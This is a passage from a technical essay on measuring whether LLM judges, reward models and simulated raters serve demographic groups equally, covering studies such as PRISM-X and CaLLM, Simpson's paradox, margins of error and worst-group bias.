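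Answers to the Eastern European voices had the lowest win rate for helpfulness, at 31.6%. They won 142 comparisons and lost 192, a gap that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Each accent took part in 450 comparisons, so the other 116 must have been ties, which the published figure counts as non-wins. Counting each tie as half a win would give a win rate of 44.4%, a much smaller disadvantage. There was little sign of rudeness, since 88% of the comparisons on respectfulness were ties. The usual fault in answers that the judge rated poorly was generic advice.

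Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues also checked the judge against 18 people. The judge saw six answers at a time and the people saw four, and both picked the best and the worst. The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model for rankings to turn these choices into a strength for each accent. By these estimates, people would prefer the answer given to a US voice over the one given to an Eastern European voice 64% of the time. Between the accents with the highest and lowest strengths, the figure was 69% for people and 55% for the judge. Eastern European and Chinese voices were at a significant disadvantage to US ones in the people's choices but not in the judge's.

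The judge got the direction of the disadvantage roughly right but understated its size, as we would expect from a judge with a high error rate. A developer who relied on it might decide that no accent needed attention. However, each combination of accent and gender used a single cloned voice, so the disadvantage may come from particular speakers or recordings rather than from an accent. In addition, the human raters were native or highly proficient English speakers, not members of the six accent groups.

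### An audit across nine attributes

An evaluator can also use a reward model as a judge by counting the answer it scores higher as the winner. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models against the PRISM ratings. They split each person's ratings into pairs and calculated how often the model gave the higher score to the answer the person preferred. For each attribute, such as age or religion, they then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's.

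| Attribute | Median difference in agreement across the nine models (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10.1 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.4 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 6.0 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | 5.8 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Age | 4.4 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Employment | 3.6 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Marital status | 3.1 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Gender | 2.3 | 0.8–5.6 |

The differences for ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine reward models, and those for location were significant for eight. The ranking of attributes by size of difference is less certain, because the difference between the highest and lowest of ten religious groups, some of them small, will be larger by chance than the same difference among three gender groups. One model had a 10.1-point difference between religions that wasn't significant.

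Such differences can create a false gap in win rates. Suppose a reward model matches 70% of G's choices and 64% of H's, and its errors are equally likely in both directions. If each group's true win rate is 70%, the observed rates will be 58.0% in G and 55.6% in H. This false gap of 2.4 points is larger than the 2.22 points that separated the two groups after MaxMin training.

A group that chooses less consistently is harder for any model to match, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model has learned that group's preferences poorly. Repeated ratings from each group would show how much agreement is possible.

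Li and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour some groups' opinions. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers. The average score was −5.47 for answers written as a white person and −6.33 for answers written as an Indigenous person. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that difference would give the higher-scoring answer a 70% chance of winning. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33 and agnostic ones −6.36, while every other religious category averaged −6.74 or lower. Because language models wrote the answers, a low score could reflect a clumsy or stereotyped imitation of a group rather than a bias against what its members think.

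### Simulated raters in PRISM-X

Unlike a general judge, a simulated rater can give two groups different verdicts on the same answers. But those verdicts depend on how the model represents each group. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details, their own account of how an AI model should behave and their description of their values.

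The experiment had two main versions. In the first, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the second, it received the same instructions as the participant, such as to discuss something controversial, and held its own conversations before ranking the models. The comparison with humans used 1,855 rounds from 497 participants.

| | Human self-consistency | GPT-4o ranks the real conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations |
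|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with humans on overall model strengths | — | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Picked the person's top-ranked model | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Kendall correlation with the person's ranking | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The human column compares the ranking each person gave with the ranking implied by their own ratings in the same round. Random guessing would pick the top model 25% of the time. The Kendall correlations mean that GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the person when it read the real conversations, and about 56% when it held its own conversations. People's rankings and ratings agreed on roughly 79% of pairs.

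GPT-4o ranked the four models in the same order as people did when it held its own conversations. When it read the real conversations instead, it swapped the top two models, personalised and pooled, which people had found hard to separate. A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from only four models, and people had quite clear preferences between some of them.

The order in which the models appeared affected the simulated raters far more than the real ones. The researchers randomised the models' positions, so if order had no effect, raters should have favoured each position 25% of the time.

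| Position of the favourite | Humans | GPT-4o ranks the real conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Simulated users' conversations also differed from real people's. Simulated users drifted towards familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Some subjects, including abortion, British immigration and news from after GPT-4o's training, came up only with real people. Simulated users also resembled each other much more than real people did, above all when they discussed emotional wellbeing. They repeated details from their profiles, wrote in polished prose and readily agreed with the chatbot. On a 10-point scale of naturalness, human messages averaged 7.28 and simulated messages 2.27.

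The tested models gave these simulated users more specific, more opinionated and somewhat more sycophantic answers than they gave in the human conversations. So replacing the users in a live conversation with simulated ones changes the prompts and the answers as well as the judge, and an evaluator can't attribute a change in the win rate to any one of them. Supplying the person's real opening message gave comparable results, which suggests that a better choice of topic wouldn't be enough to remove these differences.

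GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method as relatively naive. Newer simulators, some trained on people's actual behaviour, may do better. The experiment is still relevant to published group win rates because many of them also come from giving a model a short profile and asking it to choose.

### Why the right overall order isn't enough

A simulator can reproduce a population's overall preferences while getting every group's preferences wrong. Suppose groups G and H are the same size, and 80% of G and 60% of H prefer model A to model B. The next table compares three simulators, assuming that none of them can distinguish between members of the same group.

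| | A's win rate in G | A's win rate in H | Overall win rate | Individual choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 60% | 70% | — |
| Simulator with the correct group rates | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Simulator that ignores groups | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Simulator that reverses the groups | 60% | 80% | 70% | 56% |

All three simulators match the overall win rate exactly, even though one shows no gap between groups and another reverses it. A high correlation across the whole sample can't be used to distinguish them.

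A simulator's accuracy in predicting individual choices also doesn't show whether its group win rates are right. The simulator with the correct group rates predicts only 60% of individual choices, because it has no information about a person beyond their group. GPT-4o, with 40.1% accuracy, is a poor substitute for a particular participant, but its group win rates could still be right. To check them, an evaluator has to collect real votes from each group and compare the resulting win rates with the simulated ones.

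A simulator that mostly ignores the profile will make groups look too similar. One that gives every member the group's typical opinion will exaggerate the group's preference. For example, if 60% of a group prefers A and the simulator makes every member prefer A, A's win rate will be 100% instead of 60%. The lack of variety among simulated users in PRISM-X makes this exaggeration a realistic concern.

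Some simulated groups are defined only by an instruction, like the raters GPT-4 simulated in MaxMin-RLHF. Researchers can use them to test whether a training method handles two opposing tastes, since they define the tastes themselves. These simulations can't show how a model serves people over 55 or people in Nigeria, whose tastes the researchers would have to discover.

### Swapping the order and changing the instructions

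The simplest fix is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This removes any advantage a model gets from its position. If the evaluator gives each model half a win when the verdicts conflict, the win rate is still pulled towards 50%, as it is when the order is random. Dropping those pairs would restore the true win rate if the judge's reliance on order didn't depend on the answers. But judges rely on order most when the answers are close, so dropping conflicting pairs mostly removes close comparisons, and may remove more of them from one group than from another.

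Telling the judge to ignore a bias does much less. Hou and colleagues added an instruction about length, and at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues told every judge to disregard the language of the answers, and the preference for English still appeared.

### Checking the judge against each group

A stronger correction uses human votes from every group. The judge compares all the pairs, and members of each group vote on a random sample of them. For each group, the evaluator subtracts the judge's win rate on that sample from the win rate in the members' votes, then adds the difference to the judge's overall win rate. This corrects the judge's figure whether it is too high or too low.

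Take group G from the earlier example, where the judge's win rate was 60% and the true rate was 50%. Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs and G's members vote on 100 of them. If the judge's win rate on those 100 is 60% and the members' is 50%, the evaluator subtracts 10 points from the judge's overall 60% and gets the correct 50%. Including the judge's comparisons reduces the margin of error to about 6 points, from 10 points for the 100 human votes alone.

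If a judge disagreed with the group on 30% of pairs, equally in both directions, the margin of error after correction would be about 11 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the human votes alone. For evenly matched models, this simple correction stops helping once the judge disagrees with the group on about a quarter of comparisons. A small number of human votes therefore can't make up for the errors of the reward models and simulated raters that match people least. The votes also have to come from the group itself, because a correction based on the majority's votes would shift the estimate toward the majority's preferences.

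### Correcting judges without human votes

Some methods are designed to avoid collecting human votes. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. On 100 new prompts, the adjustment reduced disagreement between judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The method works when the judges' biases differ and partly cancel out, as when GLM-4-Flash overrates itself and GPT-4o underrates itself.

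Averaging several judges can't remove a bias that most of them share, and may reinforce it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Judges probably share biases about language, because all those in Zhou and colleagues' study followed much the same pattern across regions. Averaging them could therefore give the wrong win rate for Yoruba speakers even if the judges agree closely.

Li and colleagues instead retrained two reward models to give similar scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. The average difference in agreement between groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for the first model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the second. But both became worse at picking good answers, and the second model's accuracy on difficult chat questions dropped from 84.9% to 73.9%. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would meet the new training goal perfectly but couldn't tell good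 answers from bad ones. Anyone using this method should therefore check that agreement has risen for the worst-served group rather than only fallen for the others.

### CaLLM

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) offers a more general correction, with mathematical guarantees. It uses the judge's stated confidence that the first answer is better. A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels. A judge can be calibrated overall but not for a particular group, so CaLLM aims for multicalibration, which requires confidence to match people's choices within many groups at once.

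Write f for the judge's confidence, and let Y be 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. CaLLM divides confidence into bands, such as 60% to 70%, and defines the judge's bias for a group as:

bias = the largest value, over all bands, of |average of (Y − f) for that group in that band|

If the judge is 80% confident in the first answer on some of a group's comparisons, but the group's members prefer that answer only 65% of the time, the bias is at least 15 points. An algorithm searches a set of human choices for such gaps and adjusts the judge's confidence. It uses the original confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, so nobody has to list every group in advance.

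The tests covered five preference datasets and three kinds of bias: answer order, length and whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 available combinations of dataset and bias. Its median reduction in error was 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best results from the other methods, which included swapping the order and adjusting for length, were 36%, 22% and 31%. With the correction, accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

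To use CaLLM for a group win rate, an evaluator should average the judge's corrected confidence in the tested model instead of counting winners. If the corrected confidence is 70% on every comparison, averaging gives a win rate of 70%, while counting the more likely winners would give 100%. The evaluator must also calibrate for the right sets of comparisons, such as G's comparisons between these two models. None of the published tests involved groups of users.

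That omission matters because the main guarantee applies only if the numerical summary captures enough about the group or about the judge's errors on it. Suppose a tenth of users always prefer the first answer, and the rest prefer it 44.4% of the time. A judge that always gives the first answer a 50% chance of winning is calibrated overall but off by 50 points for the minority. If nothing in the text distinguishes the minority's comparisons, CaLLM can't detect the error. The text often won't reveal a user's age, ethnicity or politics, since all kinds of people ask questions such as how to remove a stain.

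The evaluator can solve this by giving CaLLM each person's group, which removes that source of error from the guarantee. In the tests, this reduced the order bias on one large dataset from 3.7% to 2.5%. But CaLLM then needs human choices from each of those groups, and its guarantee is weaker for small groups. With the same settings, the permitted error is about seven times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the data as for one that makes up half.

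An evaluator with enough votes from a small group to calibrate a judge could also calculate the group's win rate directly from those votes. The calibrated judge saves money only if it can also evaluate other models. A new model may write in ways that the earlier votes didn't cover, so the evaluator would still need some votes on that model from each group to check that the calibration holds.

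## Which people, which prompts and how many

A model's win rate could differ between groups even if it answered each question equally well for everyone and the judge agreed perfectly with every group. This is because groups ask different questions, and a model wins more often in groups that ask the kinds of question it is good at. The people who vote may also be unlike the rest of their group, and there are often too few of them to measure a small difference.

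### A gap created by the questions

Suppose a model wins 80% of comparisons on practical questions, such as how to fix a tap, and 40% on contested ones, such as whether to abolish inheritance tax. These rates are the same in groups G and H, but the groups ask different mixtures of questions.

| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Practical questions (model wins 80%) | 75% of prompts | 25% of prompts |
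| Contested questions (model wins 40%) | 25% of prompts | 75% of prompts |
| Overall win rate | 70% | 50% |

The group gap is 20 points, although both groups prefer the model equally often on each kind of question. To remove the effect of the mixture, an evaluator can calculate a win rate for each topic and average these rates with the same weights in both groups:

adjusted win rate of group g = sum over topics t of q(t) × W(g, t)

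Here W(g, t) is group g's win rate on topic t, and q(t) is the topic's weight. The weights add up to one. If practical and contested questions each get half the weight, the adjusted win rate is 60% in both groups.

A group can have a higher win rate than another on every topic and a lower one overall. If H's win rates were 85% on practical questions and 45% on contested ones, they would be five points higher than G's on both, but H's overall win rate would be 55%, still 15 points below G's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by E. H. Simpson.

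The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* gives an example loosely based on a discrimination suit against the University of California, Berkeley. A history department hires one of five male applicants and two of eight female applicants. A geography department hires six of eight men and four of five women. Both departments hire women at a higher rate, but the university overall hires seven of 13 men and only six of 13 women, because more of the women apply to history, where jobs are harder to get. Multiplying every number by 1,000 leaves these rates the same, so a larger sample would not remove the paradox.

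### What people ask in practice

Different groups of users ask chatbots different questions. Anthropic's Economic Index, a report series on Claude usage, found that coding made up more than half of use in India and about a third worldwide. A later Anthropic report found that people in richer countries used Claude more for work or personal matters, while those in poorer countries were more likely to use it for coursework. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to a United Nations University summary of ChatGPT usage, users with female names used it more for writing and practical guidance, and users with male names more for technical help and multimedia.

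How to treat these differences depends on why they exist. H's members might ask contested questions because they enjoy a debate, or they might have stopped asking practical ones because the model kept misunderstanding their dialect. In the second case, the mixture of questions is a result of poor service, and adjusting for it would hide some of the harm. The win rate on practical questions might also look fine, because H's members would ask only the ones the model handles well. Anthropic notes a similar selection effect in its own data, since users bring Claude the tasks they are more confident will work.

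The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about Simpson's paradox in general. Dividing the data by sex can reverse a result, and dividing it by age can restore it. Arithmetic alone can't settle which division to use, so the analyst needs to know something about the causes.

### The case for common prompts and the case against

If everyone judges answers to the same prompts, a gap in win rates between groups can't come from differences in the prompts. This is the right comparison for testing whether a model treats similar requests alike. But if the prompts come mostly from the majority, they will leave out much of what a minority asks, and members of the minority will judge answers they would never have needed.

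Win rates on each group's own prompts reflect the service that group receives. In the opening example, H's members mostly ask contested questions, on which they usually prefer the reference model's answers. A company that looked only at the adjusted win rates of 60% would miss this problem. The company could help H's members by improving its answers to contested questions for everyone, but only the unadjusted win rates would suggest that H had the most to gain.

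An evaluator who has win rates by topic doesn't have to choose, because the gap splits exactly into two parts. Write p(g, t) for the share of group g's prompts that are about topic t:

part due to the mixture = sum over t of [p(G, t) − p(H, t)] × average of W(G, t) and W(H, t)

part due to like questions = sum over t of [W(G, t) − W(H, t)] × average of p(G, t) and p(H, t)

In the version with a reversal, the difference in question mix favours G by 20 points, and the difference on similar questions favours H by 5, which leaves the 15-point gap.

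When the groups' tastes differ by topic, the weight given to each topic can decide which group appears better served. Suppose group G's win rates are 80% on practical questions and 40% on contested ones, and group H's are 70% and 50%. Using G's mixture of questions for both groups gives 70% for G and 65% for H, while using H's mixture gives 50% for G and 55% for H. If an evaluator publishes only one adjusted figure for each group, readers can't check how the choice of weights affected the comparison.

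Adjustment also works badly when a group rarely asks about a topic. If H supplied 200 comparisons and only ten involved practical questions, giving those questions half the weight would make the result depend heavily on those ten comparisons. With the original win rates of 80% and 40%, the margin of error would be about 13 points instead of 7.

### Reward models and research abstracts

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for groups that ask different questions. They object that most fairness tests give every group the same prompts, or prompts that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she", although real users seldom state their group and often want to know different things.

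Song and colleagues used eight academic disciplines as their groups, including physics, economics and computer science. They collected 2,000 papers per discipline from the online research archive arXiv. Each prompt gives a paper's title and asks for an abstract, and the answer is the paper's actual abstract. Eight reward models scored every answer. Because experts had written all the abstracts, Song and colleagues assumed that quality was equal across disciplines, so a fair reward model should give each discipline the same average score.

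The differences between disciplines were statistically significant for all eight reward models, and for each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed significantly.

These results are weaker evidence of unfairness than they seem. Abstracts in different fields differ in length, vocabulary and style, and expert authorship doesn't make them equally good answers to the prompt. In addition, Bradley–Terry training usually compares answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero point. A reward model trained only this way could give economics abstracts lower scores on average and still pick the better answer to every prompt.

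Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer. For each model, they divided the largest difference between two disciplines' scores by the average score. The two models ranked highest on a general leaderboard had the smallest results, 9.78% for ArmoRM and 12.49% for Nemotron. The largest was 262.89%. But this percentage depends on where the scale's zero is. If two disciplines score 1 and 2, the difference is 67% of the average, but if we add ten to both scores, it is 9%.

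The published test statistics allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the zero point of each model's scores. They imply that discipline accounts for about 3% of the variation in ArmoRM's scores and 16% of the variation in Nemotron's. Across the eight models, the share ranges from 3% to 18%. Nemotron, the leaderboard's top model, has the second-largest differences between groups by this measure, so the link between quality and fairness is doubtful.

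Win rates avoid the problem of scale because each comparison involves two answers to one prompt. Song and colleagues could adapt their benchmark by pairing each abstract with a version that contains a known error and checking how often the reward model prefers the original. If the errors were equally hard to spot in every discipline, differences in that rate would show where the reward model makes more mistakes.

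### Topics and rankings in PRISM

PRISM, the dataset behind the PRISM-X experiment, shows how much the questions and the people can matter. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models. Each participant was asked for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale.

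The researchers sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted who raised each one. After they allowed for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But the groups' topics overlapped a great deal. In 84% of small clusters of similar messages, the writers were at least as varied as a random draw would produce. The messages in one cluster, about whether God exists, came from seven religious people and seven non-religious ones.

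This overlap makes like-for-like comparisons possible. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same thing still disagreed about the answers, so different questions only partly explain why groups prefer different models.

The instructions also had a large effect on the rankings. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in those where people could choose any topic, and the opposite was true of Claude 2. The GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, where people ask more about coding and other tasks. An evaluator who asks for controversial questions could therefore get a different ranking from one who lets people choose the topic.

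Rankings also differed between regions. Compared with their overall positions, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Kirk and colleagues warn that such shifts can reflect topics. For example, a model may do badly with men because men ask more about aliens, a topic it handles poorly. They used a subset in which each person had equal numbers of the three types of conversation, but topics could still differ within a type. The three shifts above are also the largest among 21 models, so chance has probably exaggerated them.

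### Who gets to choose the model

PRISM also tests what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their representative American and British participants, let each sample pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Samples of ten picked worse models more often than samples of 100. Samples made up only of men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well.

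In the American data, 100 white participants picked better models for the population as a whole than 100 representative participants did, but those models were worse for people who weren't white. A sample can therefore lead to choosing models that are good on average but bad for a minority.

Participants gave even the most popular model in the American data the top rating only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others chosen at random.

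### Paid panels, prompt languages and broad groups

Like HUMAINE, PRISM recruited its participants through Prolific. Only about 10% of participants said they were unfamiliar with language models, and everyone had to speak English. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and that paid workers may have different incentives from ordinary users. Weighting the sample to match a census wouldn't correct for differences in incentives or in experience with chatbots.

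Analysts can group Arena's anonymous votes by prompt language, but this doesn't measure how well a model serves everyone who speaks that language. A programmer in Delhi who writes to a chatbot in English counts as an English user. Suppose a quarter of Hindi speakers write their prompts in Hindi and the rest write in English, and a model wins 40% of comparisons with the first group and 60% with the second. Its win rate among all Hindi speakers is 55%, but grouping by prompt language would show 40% for Hindi. People may also switch languages by topic, so the mix of questions could differ between languages.

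A win rate for a broad group can hide differences among its members. A win rate of 50% among "Asian" users could be the average of 70% among South Asian users and 30% among an equal number of East Asian users. Separate win rates would show the difference, but each would be based on half as many votes.

Splitting votes by user group can leave few for each pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* splits HUMAINE's votes by ethnicity alone and lists 14,266 for one group and 1,392 for another, in an analysis of 15 models. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the smaller group supplied an average of about 13 votes per pair.

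### Margins of error

If a model wins a share W of n independent comparisons, its margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

margin = 1.96 × √(W × (1 − W) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error beside every evaluation score. The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For a win rate of 57% in 50 comparisons, the margin is about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 71%.

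A group gap is less certain than either win rate because it contains the errors of both. To find out how many comparisons a study needs, we can adapt Miller's formula for comparing two models:

comparisons per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [W_G(1 − W_G) + W_H(1 − W_H)] / gap²

A study needs about 1,570 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between win rates near 50%. This assumes a test that limits false alarms to 5%. In the sample-size formula, the z-values are 1.96 for the false-alarm limit and 0.84 for the chance of detection.

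| Comparisons per group | Margin for one win rate | Margin for the gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 19.6 points | 28 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points | 9 points |
| 1,570 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 2 points |

A small study that finds no significant gap in win rates is only weak evidence that no gap exists. With 200 comparisons per group, it would miss a real gap of ten percentage points about half the time.

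### The 50 prompts in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues used the same 50 prompts for both groups of simulated raters and published no margins of error. Sharing prompts changes the calculation, because the groups' results are no longer independent. If r is the correlation between the two groups' verdicts across prompts, then:

(standard error of gap)² = (standard error for G)² + (standard error for H)² − 2r × (standard error for G) × (standard error for H)

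Giving both groups the same prompts usually reduces the margin of error on the difference between their win rates, because the groups often like the same answers. If their standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, the margin is 29% smaller than for independent groups. But these raters had opposite tastes, and if answers that pleased the friendly raters tended to annoy the unfriendly ones, the correlation would be negative and the margin would be larger.

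If the researchers dropped ties, the friendly raters' 57.78% would be 26 wins in 45 comparisons, and the unfriendly raters' 55.56% could be 25 in 45. If both groups judged the same 45 prompts, the margin of error on the 2.22-point gap depends on how many prompts they disagreed about. It ranges from about 4 points with one disagreement, the fewest possible, to about 27 points with 39, the most possible. Even the smallest margin is larger than the gap, so the experiment can't show which group the MaxMin model suited better.

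The 45 prompts may not have been the same for both groups, since GPT-4 could easily have declared ties on different ones. The 55.56% win rate could also be 20 wins in 36 or 15 in 27, which would mean that far more of the unfriendly raters' comparisons were ties. Publishing each verdict would show which prompts, and how many, counted for each group.

The paper's main result is more secure. In all three datasets, MaxMin's win rate in the minority group was higher than that of the model trained on the 10:1 mix, by 14.9, 10.0 and 10.6 points. Each difference has a margin of error of nearly 20 points if we treat the results as independent. Their average is 11.8 points, with a margin of about 11. This is modest evidence of an improvement, and slightly weaker than the figures suggest because all three tests used the same prompts.

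### Votes that aren't independent

The formulas for independent comparisons understate the error when one person supplies several votes. Someone who likes short answers will probably vote for the more concise model every time, so the tenth vote adds less than the first. If each person gives m votes, and the correlation between two votes from the same person is r, the study needs more votes by a factor of:

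1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten votes per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Two hundred votes from 20 people would be equivalent to about 71 independent votes, and the margin of error would rise from 7 points to nearly 12. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 4,400 votes per group instead of 1,570. Collecting one or two votes each from many people is better than collecting dozens each from a few, unless the aim is to measure how consistently people choose.

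Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate how related questions affect the uncertainty. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. A study of language groups that translates one set of prompts has the same problem, because translating 50 prompts into ten languages does not produce 500 independent prompts.

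Model judges add another kind of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that results also vary with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that included this variation. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this error. It only narrows the reported margin around the figure from one judge and one set of instructions, so the true value falls outside the margin more often. An evaluator can reduce the error by averaging over several judges and wordings.

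Averaging over several answers from the tested model also helps, because the model may answer the same prompt well once and poorly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that shared prompts and repeated answers together let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could. The improvement will be smaller for gaps between groups if the groups' tastes are opposed.

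### Why the lowest win rate is too low

The worst-group win rate can also mislead because of chance. Suppose ten groups each supply 200 comparisons, and the model's true win rate is 50% in all of them. The measured rates will vary around 50%, and the lowest will be 44.6% on average. A reader would think the model was doing about five points worse for one group.

The bias gets worse as an evaluator splits the same data into more groups. The next table shows what to expect from 2,000 comparisons when every group's true win rate is 50%.

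| Number of groups | Comparisons per group | Average lowest win rate | Average gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 49.1% | 2 points |
| 5 | 400 | 47.1% | 6 points |
| 10 | 200 | 44.6% | 11 points |
| 20 | 100 | 40.7% | 19 points |
| 40 | 50 | 34.7% | 31 points |

Real differences between groups reduce the bias but don't reverse it. The measured rate for the group that is truly worst off is correct on average. The lowest measured rate can't be higher than that group's measured rate, so it is too low on average.

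Small groups are most likely to have the lowest win rate, because their rates vary most by chance. If nine groups had 1,000 comparisons each and a tenth had 50, the smallest group would have the lowest win rate about 37% of the time even if the model suited all ten equally. It would have the highest about as often. A developer who trained the model to do better for whichever group came last would often be responding to chance variation in the smallest group's win rate.

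### Inflated measures of disparity

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this problem affects the usual summaries of how unequally a model performs. They tested six, including the difference between the best and worst groups, their ratio, and the variance across groups. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between five and 150 groups, all six overstated the true disparity. A model could therefore appear more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages and fewer people in each.

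For the variance, the size of the error is known:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Sampling error inflates the measured variance in win rates across groups, so Lum and colleagues subtract the average squared standard error from it. Suppose ten groups with 200 comparisons each have win rates near 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points across groups. The measured variance is 25, and sampling error accounts for about 12.5 of it. The corrected variance is therefore about 12.5, and the corrected standard deviation is about 3.5 points.

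Putting a margin of error around this estimate requires another correction. The bootstrap, which many analysts would use, draws new samples from the existing votes and repeats the calculation on each. Every new sample contains the chance variation in the original votes plus the variation from redrawing, so the analyst has to subtract roughly twice as much. In a simulation of 100 equally large groups with identical performance, intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time never did so with no correction or a single one, but did so 99.7% of the time with the double correction. When performance differed between groups, the intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time with no correction, 67.6% with one and 94.9% with two.

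Lum and colleagues also tried the method on a model that uses American census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners the model identified seemed to differ clearly by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a model is fair, and Lum and colleagues caution against concluding from small disparities that it is. With 15 people in a group, a serious failure could go undetected. The corrected variance also doesn't show which group is worst served, so it can't replace the separate win rates.

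### Practical corrections

Partial pooling, which HUMAINE uses, moves extreme group estimates towards the average, which reduces the bias in the lowest one. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) measured the benefit in simulated drug trials. The ordinary estimate for the subgroup that appeared to do worst was too pessimistic by 0.29 on the scale used, and its 95% interval contained the true value only 81% of the time. One form of pooling cut the bias to 0.11 and raised the coverage to 91%. With that method, the subgroup that appeared to do worst was actually the worst off in 63% of trials, up from 51%.

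The drug did nothing for members of that subgroup. The ordinary estimate was right on average, but the pooled estimate made the drug look slightly effective. *SureMap* (2024), which presents a method for estimating performance in many groups at once, describes the same trade-off: pooled estimates are generally biased but can be more accurate when samples are small. Pooling is therefore more useful for deciding which groups to investigate than for assuring a particular group that it is well served.

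Evaluators can also use half the votes to find the group with the lowest win rate and the other half to estimate that group's rate. In the example with ten identical groups, the second half would correctly give 50% on average, but with only 100 votes left in the chosen group, the margin of error would be about 10 points. If the groups do differ, the first half may also pick the wrong one, and the second half will then overstate the true lowest win rate.

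An evaluator who can afford more votes doesn't have to give up half the data. They can run a first round in every group, recruit new people from the two or three groups with the lowest win rates, and report those groups' results from the new votes alone. Recruiting from several groups makes it more likely that they include the one that is truly worst off, and the new votes are unaffected by any bad luck that may have put a group at the bottom in the first round.

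## Fairness rules applied to win rates

A developer with a precise win rate for every group still needs a rule for choosing between models. One rule is to pick the model with the smallest gap in win rate between groups, and another is to pick the one with the highest worst-group win rate. A developer could also reject any model that wins less than half its comparisons in some group, or pick the model with the highest average win rate. Suppose two groups of equal size compare four new models with the one they use now.

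| New model | Win rate in G | Win rate in H | Gap | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 54% | 6 | 54% | 57% |
| C | 70% | 51% | 19 | 51% | 60.5% |
| D | 85% | 40% | 45 | 40% | 62.5% |

Minimising the gap between groups favours A, although A loses most of its comparisons in both groups. Maximising the worst-group win rate favours B, and maximising the average favours D. The 50% floor excludes A and D but allows both B and C.

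### Equal win rates and levelling down

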